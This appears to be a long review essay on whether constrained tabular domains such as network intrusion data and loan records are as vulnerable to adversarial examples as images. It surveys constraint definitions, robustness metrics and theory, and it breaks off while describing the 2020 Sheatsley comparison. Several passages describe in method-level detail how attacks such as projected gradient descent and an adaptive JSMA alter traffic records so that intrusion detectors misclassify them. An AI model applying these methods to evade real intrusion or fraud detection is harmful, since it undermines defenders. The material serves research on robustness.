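# Are constrained domains as vulnerable to adversarial examples as images?

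## What makes a domain constrained, and what "as vulnerable" can mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of what researchers know about such inputs comes from image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category. An image reaches the model as a long list of pixel values. An attacker who can compute how each value influences the output can change thousands of them slightly, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known case in which a model classified pictures of school buses as ostriches. Hardly any rules about pixels limited the attacker. Pixel values must stay between a minimum and a maximum, but *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), in contrasting images with tables,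 notes that an attacker can meet this requirement by clipping, which means resetting any value outside the range to the nearest limit.

For example, an intrusion detection model labels summaries of network traffic as harmless or as attacks. Each summary describes a flow, the packets that two machines exchange in one conversation, in a few dozen columns such as protocol, service, duration and packet counts. Some columns record TCP flags, which the Transmission Control Protocol uses to open, acknowledge and close connections. UDP, the other common protocol, has no connections and no such flags. An attack borrowed from image research treats the flag column like any other number, and may well raise it on a UDP flow because that changes the model's output. The altered record fools the model, but no machine could have sent the traffic it describes. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that such records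 pose no risk because any vigilant system can discard them.

In a constrained domain, inputs must obey rules that link or limit their features. A feature is one of the numbers a model reads, here one column. Network traffic is the usual example, but loan applications, payment records and sensor readings from industrial plants are also constrained.

### The rules in a loan record

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses credit requests modelled on public data from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Its constraints on these data are 94 bounds on single columns, 19 columns that the attacker cannot change and 10 relations between columns. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts such constraints into four types, and lists in other papers differ mainly in which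 types they combine.

A bound limits one column: the loan amount must be positive. A data type fixes what kind of value a column can hold. The term of the loan, for instance, has to be one of the lengths that the lender offers. Models usually read such a choice as several columns, one for each option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest ("one-hot" encoding). An attack that moves every column a little can leave 0.7 under one length and 0.3 under another, which is no loan at all. Relations tie columns together. The monthly instalment *I* follows from the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the number of months *T*:

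I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Somebody who borrows $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month pays $332.14 a month. An attacker who raises the amount to $10,500 must also raise the instalment to $348.75 to keep the record consistent. Other columns are immutable, meaning that the attacker cannot change them, such as the borrower's history at a credit bureau.

With these rules in hand one can write down the set of changes that an attacker may make to a record *x*:

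Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

Here δ is the change, Ω is the list of constraints and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures the size of the change. The usual norms are L0, which counts the changed features, L2, which is straight-line distance, and L-infinity, which is the largest change to any one feature. A change is permitted if it is within the budget and satisfies the constraints. For images, researchers normally impose only the budget. Adding constraints can remove changes from the permitted set but not add any, and the dispute is about whether it removes the ones that would have fooled the model.

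Unlike bounds, types and relations, immutability depends on the value that a column held before the attack. Simonetto and colleagues express constraints in a small formal language with arithmetic on columns and constants, comparisons, membership in a list of allowed values, and "and" and "or". The language also has a symbol for the original value, which immutability needs because the rule requires the new value to equal the old one. Anyone can check an instalment from the altered record alone, but they can't tell from it whether the date of birth has changed, because the altered values could validly describe somebody else.

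### Limits of the domain and limits of the attacker

Papers often blur the distinction between domain constraints and attacker constraints. A domain constraint is a rule that every real input satisfies, whoever produced it. An attacker constraint limits what a particular attacker can change, or requires the altered input to still have some effect. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) draws much the same distinction between constrained domains and constrained adversaries. Its example of a feature the attacker can't control is the round-trip time of packets, which depends on the network. An altered malicious flow must also still carry out its attack, and an altered phishing page must still resemble the site it imitates.

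The two kinds of limit can have opposite effects. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on IEEE-CIS, a public set of online transactions. When they repaired the category columns after every step of the attack, the average number of valid records that changed the model's output rose from 0 to 93.7. When they also froze the columns that a fraudster could not plausibly influence, it fell to 4.3. On the Lending Club data, the same kind of freeze raised the count, apparently because an attack that could change fewer columns also broke fewer rules. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the columns an attacker can change are the ones the model relies on. When a study reports that constraints helped, the benefit may therefore come from the domain or from the limits placed on the assumed attacker,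 and a reader has to check which.

### Valid and realisable

A valid example is an altered feature vector that satisfies the stated constraints, so validity depends on which constraints a study states. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Of these, 38 enforced bounds and types, 33 enforced immutability and 28 enforced relations between features, but only 13 enforced all of these. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a testing tool that flags an example as invalid when its category columns break the one-hot pattern. That check would miss a loan whose instalment contradicts its amount, which Simonetto and colleagues would reject.

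A realisable example has to meet a harder test: someone must be able to produce it as a real object (traffic, a program, a transaction) that still serves the attacker's purpose. Every real object yields a feature vector that obeys the true rules of its domain, but a vector can pass every rule that researchers wrote down and still match no traffic that anyone could send. Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) concede that turning an altered vector back into a network flow can be difficult or outright impossible, in part because intrusion datasets do not always include the original packets. They instead keep each altered feature within the range already seen for its class of attack, arguing that this preserves the attack's behaviour. This is a reasonable proxy, but weaker evidence than replaying the traffic. Other researchers work in the problem space, where they alter the traffic or program itself,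 rather than in the feature space of numerical vectors.

In most of these papers, "feasible", "realistic" and "valid" all mean roughly that the vector satisfies the rules, but readers can easily take any of them to mean that someone built the object the vector represents.

Text is also constrained in the sense that words are discrete and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) list language processing among the fields to which adversarial research spread after images. More often, though, papers group text with images and treat tables separately, as *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) does. The reason seems to be how people check the result. An attack on text, such as deliberate misspelling, has to keep the text readable, and a person can read an altered review and say whether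 it still praises the product, but nobody can check a row of packet rates that way.

### How an invalid attempt counts

Researchers usually report either robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack reaches its goal. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the two add up to 100% only if the model classified every attacked input correctly before the attack.

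In constrained domains, measured vulnerability also depends on how invalid attempts are counted. Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) and Simonetto and colleagues (2024) both count an altered record that breaks a constraint as correctly classified, whatever label the model gave it. Suppose an attacker alters 100 records that the model had classified correctly. The model mislabels 90 of the altered records, and 60 of those 90 break a constraint. Without a validity check, the attack success rate is 90% and robust accuracy is 10%. With the check, only 30 attempts count as successes, so the success rate is 30% and robust accuracy is 70%. If the invalid attempts were instead left out of the count, and the ten failed attempts were all valid, the success rate would be 30 out of 40, or 75%.

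Real results can be more extreme than the invented ones. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for images, against a neural network that detects botnet traffic, which comes from hijacked computers under a common controller. PGD repeatedly changes the input to raise the model's loss, the measure of its error, and brings the input back within the perturbation budget after each step. The attack fooled the network on 100% of the flows when the researchers ignored the constraints and on 0% when they enforced them.

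The rule makes sense for a system that rejects impossible records before the model sees them, or for a domain where impossible records cannot arise. Elsewhere it overstates the model's robustness, for example when a lender's web form accepts an inconsistent application. Silva and colleagues use a less strict approach, AURORA, which gives an example less weight as its distance from the original grows beyond a threshold. It adds a penalty for broken category columns, but the weight never quite reaches zero. They also remark that no universal metric of robustness exists, and the wide differences between these choices support that view.

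A low success rate under the strict rule can mean that few valid adversarial examples exist, or that the attack was bad at staying inside the rules and a better one would have found plenty. Zeng and colleagues separated the two explanations on the Lending Club data. When they ran an ordinary attack and filtered out the invalid results afterwards, 3.7 successful examples remained, averaged over three runs, which on its own would have made the model look safe. When they built the instalment formula and the frozen columns into the attack itself, they got 2,832.3 with the same model and perturbation budget.

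### Three readings of the question

"Are constrained domains as vulnerable as images?" runs together questions that need different evidence and can have different answers.

The question may be whether valid adversarial examples exist at all. One altered flow that obeys every rule and fools the detector proves that they do for that detector, but failed attacks, however many, can't prove that none exist.

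The question may instead be whether such examples are harder to find. The relevant evidence is then how many steps, model queries or hours an attack needs, and whether standard attacks succeed or only purpose-built ones do. A domain could have a valid adversarial example close to nearly every input, yet every off-the-shelf attack could fail to find one. That would give some practical protection until somebody wrote a better attack, but it would be little evidence of how robust the model is.

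In ordinary use, "as vulnerable" probably comes closer to meaning that a model for traffic or loan records fails as often as an image model when both attackers have a comparable budget. This is the most demanding reading. A measured success rate is only a lower bound on how often a model can fail, so a fair comparison needs attacks of similar strength in both domains. It also needs a definition of "comparable budget".

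### Why budgets are hard to compare

For images, the perturbation budget is a proxy for what a person would notice. All the features share the same unit, and if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, people will generally see the same picture. The proxy is imperfect even for images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives the example of rotated copies of an image, which look almost identical to a viewer but are far apart by any of the usual norms.

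Changes to a table can't be judged by eye as changes to an image can, and the columns have no common unit, since one may hold a salary, another an age and another a marital status. Kireev and colleagues ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and they conclude that the term has no clear meaning for this kind of data. Researchers commonly get around the problem by rescaling the columns and applying a norm to the result, but the choice of scale then determines how much an attacker can change each value. If incomes in a dataset run from zero to $200,000 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change an income by $20,000. If the dataset also included one applicant who earns $2 million, the same budget would allow a change of $200,000, even though nothing about the attacker had changed.

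Sheatsley and colleagues prefer L0, the number of changed features, in their 2020 and 2021 papers. They argue that nobody perceives network features, that distances between columns of different kinds have no sensible interpretation, and that which features an attacker can change is more informative than how far he can push each one. But Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that going from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature, yet may turn a creditworthy applicant into one whom the lender is right to refuse. The count also depends on the encoding, since the same change alters two columns in one-hot form.

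L0, which counts the features changed, does not put traffic and images on a common scale either. Suppose an attacker may change 5 of the 40 columns in a flow record. For a 784-pixel image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the equivalent could be 5 pixels or the same proportion, one eighth of the image, which is 98 pixels. The choice could easily decide which domain looks safer, and no principle seems to favour either option.

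Kireev and colleagues would replace similarity with what the change costs the attacker, measured in money where possible. Their cost function can treat an increase and a decrease in a feature differently, and the cost can be compared with the gain. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector can afford to spend more than one who gets $200 past it. This is surely the better measure for a bank, but it does little for the comparison with images, since a pixel costs nothing to change. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) think perception can still matter for tables. They cite research with a major bank where human operators could catch a suspicious application by hand, and they keep an L2 limit partly for that reason. Norms remain the default in practice, and 34 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed used one as an attack objective. Zeng and colleagues describe their own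 budget as a stress test, not a model of what an attack would cost.

### Two expectations

Before any experiment, a well-informed person could expect constrained domains to be as vulnerable as images or less so. One view is that constraints protect the model, because attacks on images depend on the attacker being able to change every feature freely and independently. Constraints remove that freedom, which makes many of the changes that would have fooled the model impossible and the rest harder to reach. In a domain as rigid as network traffic or executable programs, there may be inputs for which no permitted change fools the model.

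On the other view, constraints reduce the attacker's options but don't eliminate them. The attacker needs only one permitted change that moves the record across the model's decision boundary. Dozens of columns may remain free to change, and even a handful could be enough if the model relies heavily on them. A model can still misclassify records that the domain's rules allow. Two studies by overlapping teams, published a year apart, supported opposite views.

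## What theory predicts when an attacker's moves are restricted

For any single model, the view that constraints protect is right almost by definition. At a given budget, constraints only remove changes from the permitted set, so they can't raise the number of vulnerable records. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) states this for changes that must lie in a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. It defines a subspace's fooling rate as the share of inputs that the best possible attacker can push over the decision boundary using only changes in that subspace. That rate never exceeds the rate for an attacker who can move in every direction.

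The argument applies to the best possible attacker, and real attacks are weaker. This is how Zeng and colleagues could freeze columns in the Lending Club data and get more successful examples.

The argument also doesn't carry over to a comparison of two domains. Suppose that constraints lower the share of vulnerable flows for an intrusion detector from 99% to 95%, while an image classifier is vulnerable on 90% of its pictures. The constraints helped, but the detector is still more vulnerable than the classifier. The two domains also differ in their models, data, number of features and what the attack budget means. The detector has no unconstrained version to compare it with, because every record it was trained on satisfied the constraints. Comparing the domains therefore requires knowing how vulnerable the model would have been without the constraints and how much they reduce that vulnerability.

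### The direction of a constraint

For a linear model, one can calculate exactly the smallest L2 change that brings a record to the decision boundary. The model computes a score w·x + b, where x is the record, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It assigns one label to positive scores and the other to negative ones. The smallest change has length |score| / ‖w‖ and is parallel to w. With two columns, weights w = (3, 4) and a score of 5, the length of w is 5 and the distance to the boundary is 1.

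If the change must lie in a subspace, the projection of w onto that subspace replaces w in the formula, because only that part of w helps the attacker. If the two changes must cancel, for example because the columns split a fixed total, the projection has length 0.71 and the distance grows to 7.07. If the two changes must be equal, the projection has length 4.95 and the distance is 1.01. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the formula for other norms. The table gives the smallest change under two of those norms for the same model and record.

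| Permitted changes | Smallest L2 change | Smallest L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both columns change equally | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Only the second column changes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Only the first column changes | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| The two changes cancel | 7.07 | 5.00 |
| The changes stand in the ratio 4 to −3 | impossible | impossible |

Every row after the first imposes one constraint and leaves the attacker one free direction. The protection this gives ranges from none (equal changes, under L-infinity) to complete. Protection therefore depends on how the directions left open by a domain's rules line up with the directions to which the model is sensitive, and the number of rules is a poor guide to it.

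The loan record has a constraint of this kind. At 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is always 3.32% of the amount, so an attacker who can't change the rate or the term can only move the amount and the instalment together along a line. If the model counts both a larger loan and a larger instalment against the applicant, this constraint hinders the attacker little, because lowering the amount also lowers the instalment and both changes help him. If he can also change the rate, the permitted records form a curved surface and the calculation holds only for small changes. The calculation also doesn't cover bounds, because they block movement in one direction but allow it in the opposite one.

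### Random restrictions

Restrictions such as network protocols are designed, but random restrictions make a useful baseline because their typical effect depends only on how many dimensions the attacker keeps. A random subspace with k of d dimensions contains, on average, k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. It captures about √(k/d) of the length of w, so the smallest successful change grows by about √(d/k). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove this for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. An attacker who keeps 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as large. They point out that people might still not notice such a change in a complex photograph.

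For models with curved boundaries, they also assume that the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the attack. The fewer dimensions the attacker keeps, the flatter it has to be. To check whether real networks meet this condition, they measured the smallest change within random subspaces that fooled each of four image classifiers, using 1,000 random samples for each, and divided the result by the prediction. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the attacker had only one dimension in a hundred. Ratios for individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the digit classifier at that setting.

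The rule is also much less precise for tables with few columns. With at least 250 free dimensions, the correction factor for the squared cost lies roughly between 0.8 and 1.3. For a random five-dimensional subspace of a 40-column record, the rule predicts a cost of 2.8 times the original, but the bounds of Fawzi and colleagues give a range from about 1.5 to 8.5 times, with a probability of at least 70%. Most tabular datasets are closer in size to this example than to a photograph.

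Godfrey and colleagues measured the success rate of an actual attack rather than the smallest adversarial change. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a larger one on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and a still larger one on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For each image they randomly chose which pixel values the attacker could change, froze the rest and ran 16 steps of PGD. They repeated this for different combinations of budget and number of free values. With some standard step sizes, PGD never used its full budget, which would have made the restricted attacker look weaker than he was. They therefore matched the step size to the budget and, under L-infinity, to the number of free dimensions.

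They found that success depended on the budget and the number of free dimensions almost entirely through one quantity:

ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm that limits the change. For L2, q is 2 and the formula contains the same square root as before. For L-infinity, q is 1 because, in a linear model, every free feature can move by the full ε and adds its own share to the change in the score. An attacker who controls a quarter of the features therefore gets about a quarter of the effect. The attacker can make up for the loss with four times the budget under L-infinity, or twice under L2.

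The fit looks good, since the success curves for different numbers of free dimensions nearly coincide when plotted against the combined quantity, whereas they lie well apart when plotted against the budget. But Godfrey and colleagues give no statistic for the fit, so the evidence is the overlap of the curves, which is worse under the L1 norm (the sum of all the changes). Success dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions, which is four columns in a 40-column flow record.

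That threshold may not apply to network data, because the experiments used only image models and random subspaces. Godfrey and colleagues note that a well-chosen subspace probably gives the attacker a higher success rate. In 2020, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues also chose features at random when they limited an attacker to as few as five, but they used network data.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the concept of adversarial viability to explain how much better a chosen subspace can be. A subspace is viable if, for most inputs, it contains a substantial part of the model's gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. In the networks they tested, the gradients at different inputs had a lot in common, and one direction was far more prominent than the others. An attacker who may move only along that direction can still fool the model on many inputs. If the subspace is instead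 at right angles to the gradient, as in the last row of the table, no budget is large enough to fool a linear model.

A domain's rules could fall anywhere between the two. The model learned from data that obey the rules, so its gradient is not independent of them. The rules therefore can't simply be treated as random, even though the people who wrote them were not thinking of the gradient.

### Whether any model could be robust

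The results so far are for a fixed model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that for some kinds of data, no robust model is possible.

Their main setting is a cube with d dimensions, in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. Each class is a probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value that the density of a class reaches. The classifier must give every point of the cube a label. Take a class whose label covers at most half of the cube, and draw a random point from that class. With probability at least

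1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets the point wrong already or gives a wrong label to some other point within L2 distance ε. The shape of the decision boundary doesn't matter. The proof rests on a fact of high-dimensional geometry: take any region that fills half the cube, add everything within a short distance of it, and the result covers nearly the whole cube. The wrong labels together fill at least half, so nearly every point is close to one.

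If a class spreads evenly over the cube, U is 1 and, by the formula, at least 99.97% of its points are within distance 1 of a wrong label. That distance is a twenty-eighth of the cube's diagonal for a 784-pixel image, but about a sixth for a 40-column table. The version for L0, the norm that Sheatsley and colleagues prefer for network data, also requires a proportionally larger change when there are fewer features. The probability is then at least 1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/d), where ε is now the number of changed features. This guarantees success on half of an evenly spread class if an attacker can change 33 of 784 pixels (4%) or 8 of 40 columns (20%).

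No real class spreads evenly, and any concentration weakens the guarantee. If a class occupies only half the range in each of ten columns, U is at least 1,024 and the 8 columns become 19. An exact relation such as the instalment formula confines the records to a surface with no volume, which makes U infinite and removes the guarantee. For images that lie on such a surface, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This helps less with a table, because a noisy loan record breaks the formula, and the adversarial examples that the theorem then provides may not be valid.

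They also mention that the theorem may not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", though an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into that category. A system that rejects impossible records does something similar, and this defense works better in fraud or intrusion detection, because a fraudster gains nothing from a payment the bank refuses as malformed.

Shafahi and colleagues found in their experiments that the number of dimensions does not determine how easily a classifier is fooled. They compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the digit data being more concentrated.

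Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, assume that a robust classifier exists and derive what the data must then look like. If some classifier on d-dimensional data keeps its error below a small level for every L2 change up to ε, then at least one class must put nearly all its probability on a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε). If the classes are of equal size, all of them must. This is because the points that no attack can move out of the region with their label lie at least ε from its edge, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. Removing an outer layer one tenth of the radius thick from a ball leaves 1.5% of its volume in 40 dimensions, and less than one part in 10^35 in 784. Data in a table with few columns therefore don't need to be nearly as concentrated as images for a robust classifier to exist.

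Concentration is necessary for a robust classifier in this setting but not sufficient, since two classes can concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on its own small set and these sets are at least 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. The classifier labels every point near a set with that set's class. In one of their examples, two classes lie in thin slabs around two perpendicular planes, and the error under attack is at most about 2ε, all of it near where the planes cross.

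This distinction matters for constrained domains because a domain constraint applies to every record, whatever its class. The instalment formula, for example, holds for both good and bad loans. Shared rules therefore supply the concentration that a robust classifier needs, but they don't separate the classes. The rules confine records to a surface with fewer dimensions, but the classes may well overlap on that surface, so whether a robust classifier exists is still an open question.

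The attacker Pal and colleagues consider can also make any change within the budget, including one that leaves the surface. If the attacker has to stay on the surface or can't change certain columns, a model can be robust without any concentration. For example, a detector is robust if it relies only on a column the attacker can't control. A robust classifier can also be useless. Pal and colleagues mention data with 95% dogs and 5% cats, for which a model that always answers "dog" is hard to attack. Fraud data are usually at least that imbalanced, so robust accuracy over all records can look excellent for a model that never detects fraud.

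### What ordinary training finds

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not produce it, and Pal and colleagues offer no general method for finding one. Suppose, in a variation on the linear example, that two columns are always equal in real data. Only the sum of their weights then matters, so a model with weights (3, 4) and one with weights (103, −96) give the same score on any real record, and valid data can't be used to distinguish them. For a record with a score of 5, an attacker who ignores the rule needs a change of length 1 against the first model but only 0.036 against the second. An attacker who keeps the columns equal needs a change of length 1.01 against either model.

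Something like this happened when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which amounts to adding equality constraints. They prove that the enlarged digits are no harder to classify robustly, provided the attacker's budget grows with the size of the image. But ordinary training missed the robust classifiers that the proof shows are possible, and the ones it produced were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarial training recovered most of the robustness the theory allows, with each doubling of the resolution roughly doubling the change needed to fool the classifier.

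Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain one way this can happen. They study a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie entirely in a subspace. Training adjusts each hidden unit's weights only along directions in which the data vary. The weights keep their random starting values in the remaining directions, so the network stays sensitive to changes that carry no information. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with enough of these spare directions, a single small change along them flips the label of many inputs. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the problem. Even a network with two hidden units would need more than 160 spare dimensions, so the proof doesn't apply to a 40-column table, though a network trained on one may still be vulnerable in practice.

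Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that in the setting of Melamed and colleagues, the leftover weights lose their influence if training runs to completion. They attribute the vulnerability to noise and to offsets between clusters of data, which extend into the spare directions and leave permanent weights there. For networks of the same kind, they prove that the change needed to fool the model shrinks as the gap between the number of features and the number of dimensions in which the data vary grows. Under L-infinity, it shrinks towards zero. The gap is large for images. MNIST has 784 pixels, and three methods estimate its local dimension at between about 13 and 38.

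If Haldar and colleagues are right, domains with exact rules might be less vulnerable than images. A lender's software computes the instalment from a formula, so real records differ from it only by rounding, which leaves little noise for a model to pick up. However, they accept that training stops early in practice, in which case the leftover weights still matter.

On either account, the easy attacks move a record off the surface on which the data lie. To the extent that the rules define that surface, an attacker who has to obey them can't use those attacks. This is probably the best theoretical argument that constrained domains are safer. According to Haldar and colleagues, the attacker is left with changes along the surface, where a well-trained model is mostly right and a record altered enough to cross the model's decision boundary tends to actually belong to the other class.

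This protection is limited because the rules usually allow far more than the data contain. A loan application can satisfy every bound and relation and still describe an applicant unlike any the lender has seen. The model has to extrapolate for that application just as it does for an impossible one, even though the attacker has broken no rule. The protection therefore depends on how closely the rules match the real data. That varies between datasets, and none of these theorems determines it.

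### Categories, counts and mixed tables

Most tables mix continuous numbers with categories, yes-or-no flags and whole-number counts, and several assumptions behind the results above then fail.

Changing a category moves the input by a fixed distance. In one-hot form, switching the loan term changes two columns by 1 each, an L2 change of 1.41. With a smaller budget the attacker can't change the term, and a larger one gives him no further benefit from changing it. Under L-infinity the threshold is 1, the full range of a rescaled column, so with a budget of 0.1 he can't change any category in the table. Success therefore rises in steps as the budget grows, and the smooth formula of Godfrey and colleagues need not hold. The projection calculation fails too, because a third of a permitted change isn't necessarily permitted.

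The assumption about densities also fails. A flag that takes only the values 0 and 1 puts all its probability on two points, which makes U infinite even if the columns are unrelated. The results of Dohmatob and colleagues require a gradient, so they don't apply to decision trees, which are common for tables and have scores that stay flat and then jump.

The L0 result is the most likely to carry over to constrained domains, since counting changed columns makes sense for any type of data. Shafahi and colleagues adapt its proof from work by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. His inequality holds for categories as well as numbers, but it requires the columns to vary independently, and they don't when they are related to each other.

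Some theory has definitions broad enough to cover data from constrained domains. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines robust learning for an arbitrary perturbation set, which could be a list of the records an attacker can reach from a given one. But its result on efficiently learning linear classifiers from data with random label errors covers only changes within a norm budget.

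Huang's preprint *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) goes further in building restrictions into the theory. It gives each input its own family of admissible paths and defines "escape energy" as the least cost of reaching the decision boundary along one of them. The cost need not be symmetric, so it could express the idea of Kireev and colleagues that raising a value and lowering it may cost an attacker different amounts. Huang also separates whether an escape exists from whether a particular attack can find it.

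His assumptions nevertheless exclude most tables. The data must lie on a smooth surface and the paths must be continuous, but no continuous path of valid records leads from "employed" to "unemployed". He also assumes that every input has at least one admissible path to the boundary, which is what needs to be established for a payment record with most of its columns frozen.

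## The 2020 comparison of network data with images

The claim that constraints do not protect a model comes mainly from a 2020 preprint by Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues. They expected network rules to make intrusion detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, ran the same attacks on both, and concluded that the rules gave no protection. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a peer-reviewed 2022 journal article by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, reported the same experiments and drew a narrower conclusion.

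### The data and the models

NSL-KDD, the older of the two network datasets, is based on traffic from 1998. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, describes the setting as military IT, with scripts generating synthetic traffic and people carrying out the more complex tasks. A 1999 competition used a version of these data, which then became a standard test for intrusion detectors. In 2009 Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues described serious problems with that version, and NSL-KDD is the revision that followed. One problem was duplicate records. Removing them cut the attack records in the training part by more than 93%, according to IEEE's *NSL-KDD*. The University of New Brunswick, which maintains the revised dataset, says it may not represent real networks perfectly but considers it a useful benchmark because so few public datasets exist.

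Each NSL-KDD record uses 41 features to describe a network connection, and one-hot encoding turns these into 123 columns. The record's label is "benign" or one of four kinds of attack: denial of service, probing a network for weaknesses, an outsider gaining access to a machine ("remote to local"), and an ordinary user gaining administrator rights ("user to root").

The second dataset, UNSW-NB15, dates from 2015. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia built it from the output of IXIA PerfectStorm, a commercial traffic generator. It has 48 features, nine kinds of attack and a benign class. Fraunhofer FKIE's *UNSW-NB15* reports that the traffic was recorded over 31 hours on fewer than 45 machines and that the benign traffic is synthetic. Researchers still worry about the quality of such data, and a 2025 survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets*, treats improving it as unfinished work.

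For images, Sheatsley and colleagues used the MNIST digits and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 42 classes. They shrank the signs to 30 by 30 colour pixels, or 2,700 values per image.

Sheatsley and colleagues trained five models on each dataset, each on a separate fifth of the training data. The network models were small fully connected neural networks, and the image models were convolutional. Average accuracy on unaltered test data was 77% for NSL-KDD, 75% for UNSW-NB15, 98% for MNIST and 82% for GTSRB. The NSL-KDD models were about as good as the best they found in the literature. The traffic-sign models were well short of the 97% that others had reached.

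### Constraints from the transport protocol

Sheatsley and colleagues did not write out the rules of internet traffic. They chose one feature by hand, the transport protocol, as the "primary feature", meaning a feature whose value limits what other features can hold. In NSL-KDD the protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP (which carries error and diagnostic messages). A simple heuristic then derived the constraints from the training data. If at least one training record shows a column in use under a protocol, the protocol allows that column. IRC, a chat service, appears only in TCP records, so only TCP allows it. Each constraint has the form

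protocol is k ⇒ x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ

where Y₁ is the set of values that the first feature may take under protocol k, and so on. For NSL-KDD, the heuristic allowed 112 columns under TCP, 27 under UDP and 29 under ICMP.

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints are too strict in some places, because they forbid combinations that real networks permit but the dataset doesn't contain. The constraints are also too loose, which matters more for whether rules protect a model. They limit only one column at a time, so they don't tie two numbers together the way the instalment formula ties a loan's columns. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that two NSL-KDD columns, the share of recent connections to the same service and the share to different services, are practically inverses of each other. An attack could set both to 100% without breaking any constraint.

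### An attack that changes one column at a time

Their attack adapts the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA), an existing method that changes a few influential features and leaves the rest alone. That suits the L0 norm. The attacker wants a malicious record to come out as "benign", and the attack repeats these steps until it does or until the budget runs out:

1. For each column, compute how a small increase would affect the model's output for "benign" and the sum of its outputs for all other classes.
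2. Keep only the columns where these two effects have opposite signs. If an increase raises "benign" and lowers the rest, the column should go up. If it does the reverse, the column should go down.
3. Change the column with the most influence.
4. If the change conflicts with the protocol, repair the record.

The original JSMA could only move features in a direction fixed in advance. Sheatsley and colleagues call their version the Adaptive JSMA because it picks the direction for each feature.

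The paper's example of a repair starts with a UDP flow that uses TFTP, a basic file-transfer service. The attack finds that switching the service to FTP would help most, but only TCP allows FTP. It therefore changes the protocol from UDP to TCP, sets to zero every column that TCP does not allow, and continues searching among the columns TCP does allow. If several protocols allow the chosen column but the current one doesn't, the attack switches to whichever influences the output most. All these extra changes count towards the L0 distance.

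The repaired record satisfies the constraints, but the procedure also shows that they forbid little. If the attack's first change conflicts with them, the attack can keep it by making a few more changes, and once a flow has become a TCP flow, 112 of the 123 columns are open to change. It is also hard to see how a flood of UDP packets could become an FTP session over TCP and still be the same network attack. The constraints don't rule this out, because they are domain constraints only.

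### One change for every record

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many inputs. An attacker can compute it in advance and apply it to each new record. Sheatsley and colleagues looked for universal perturbations that satisfy constraints, and called them "adversarial sketches".

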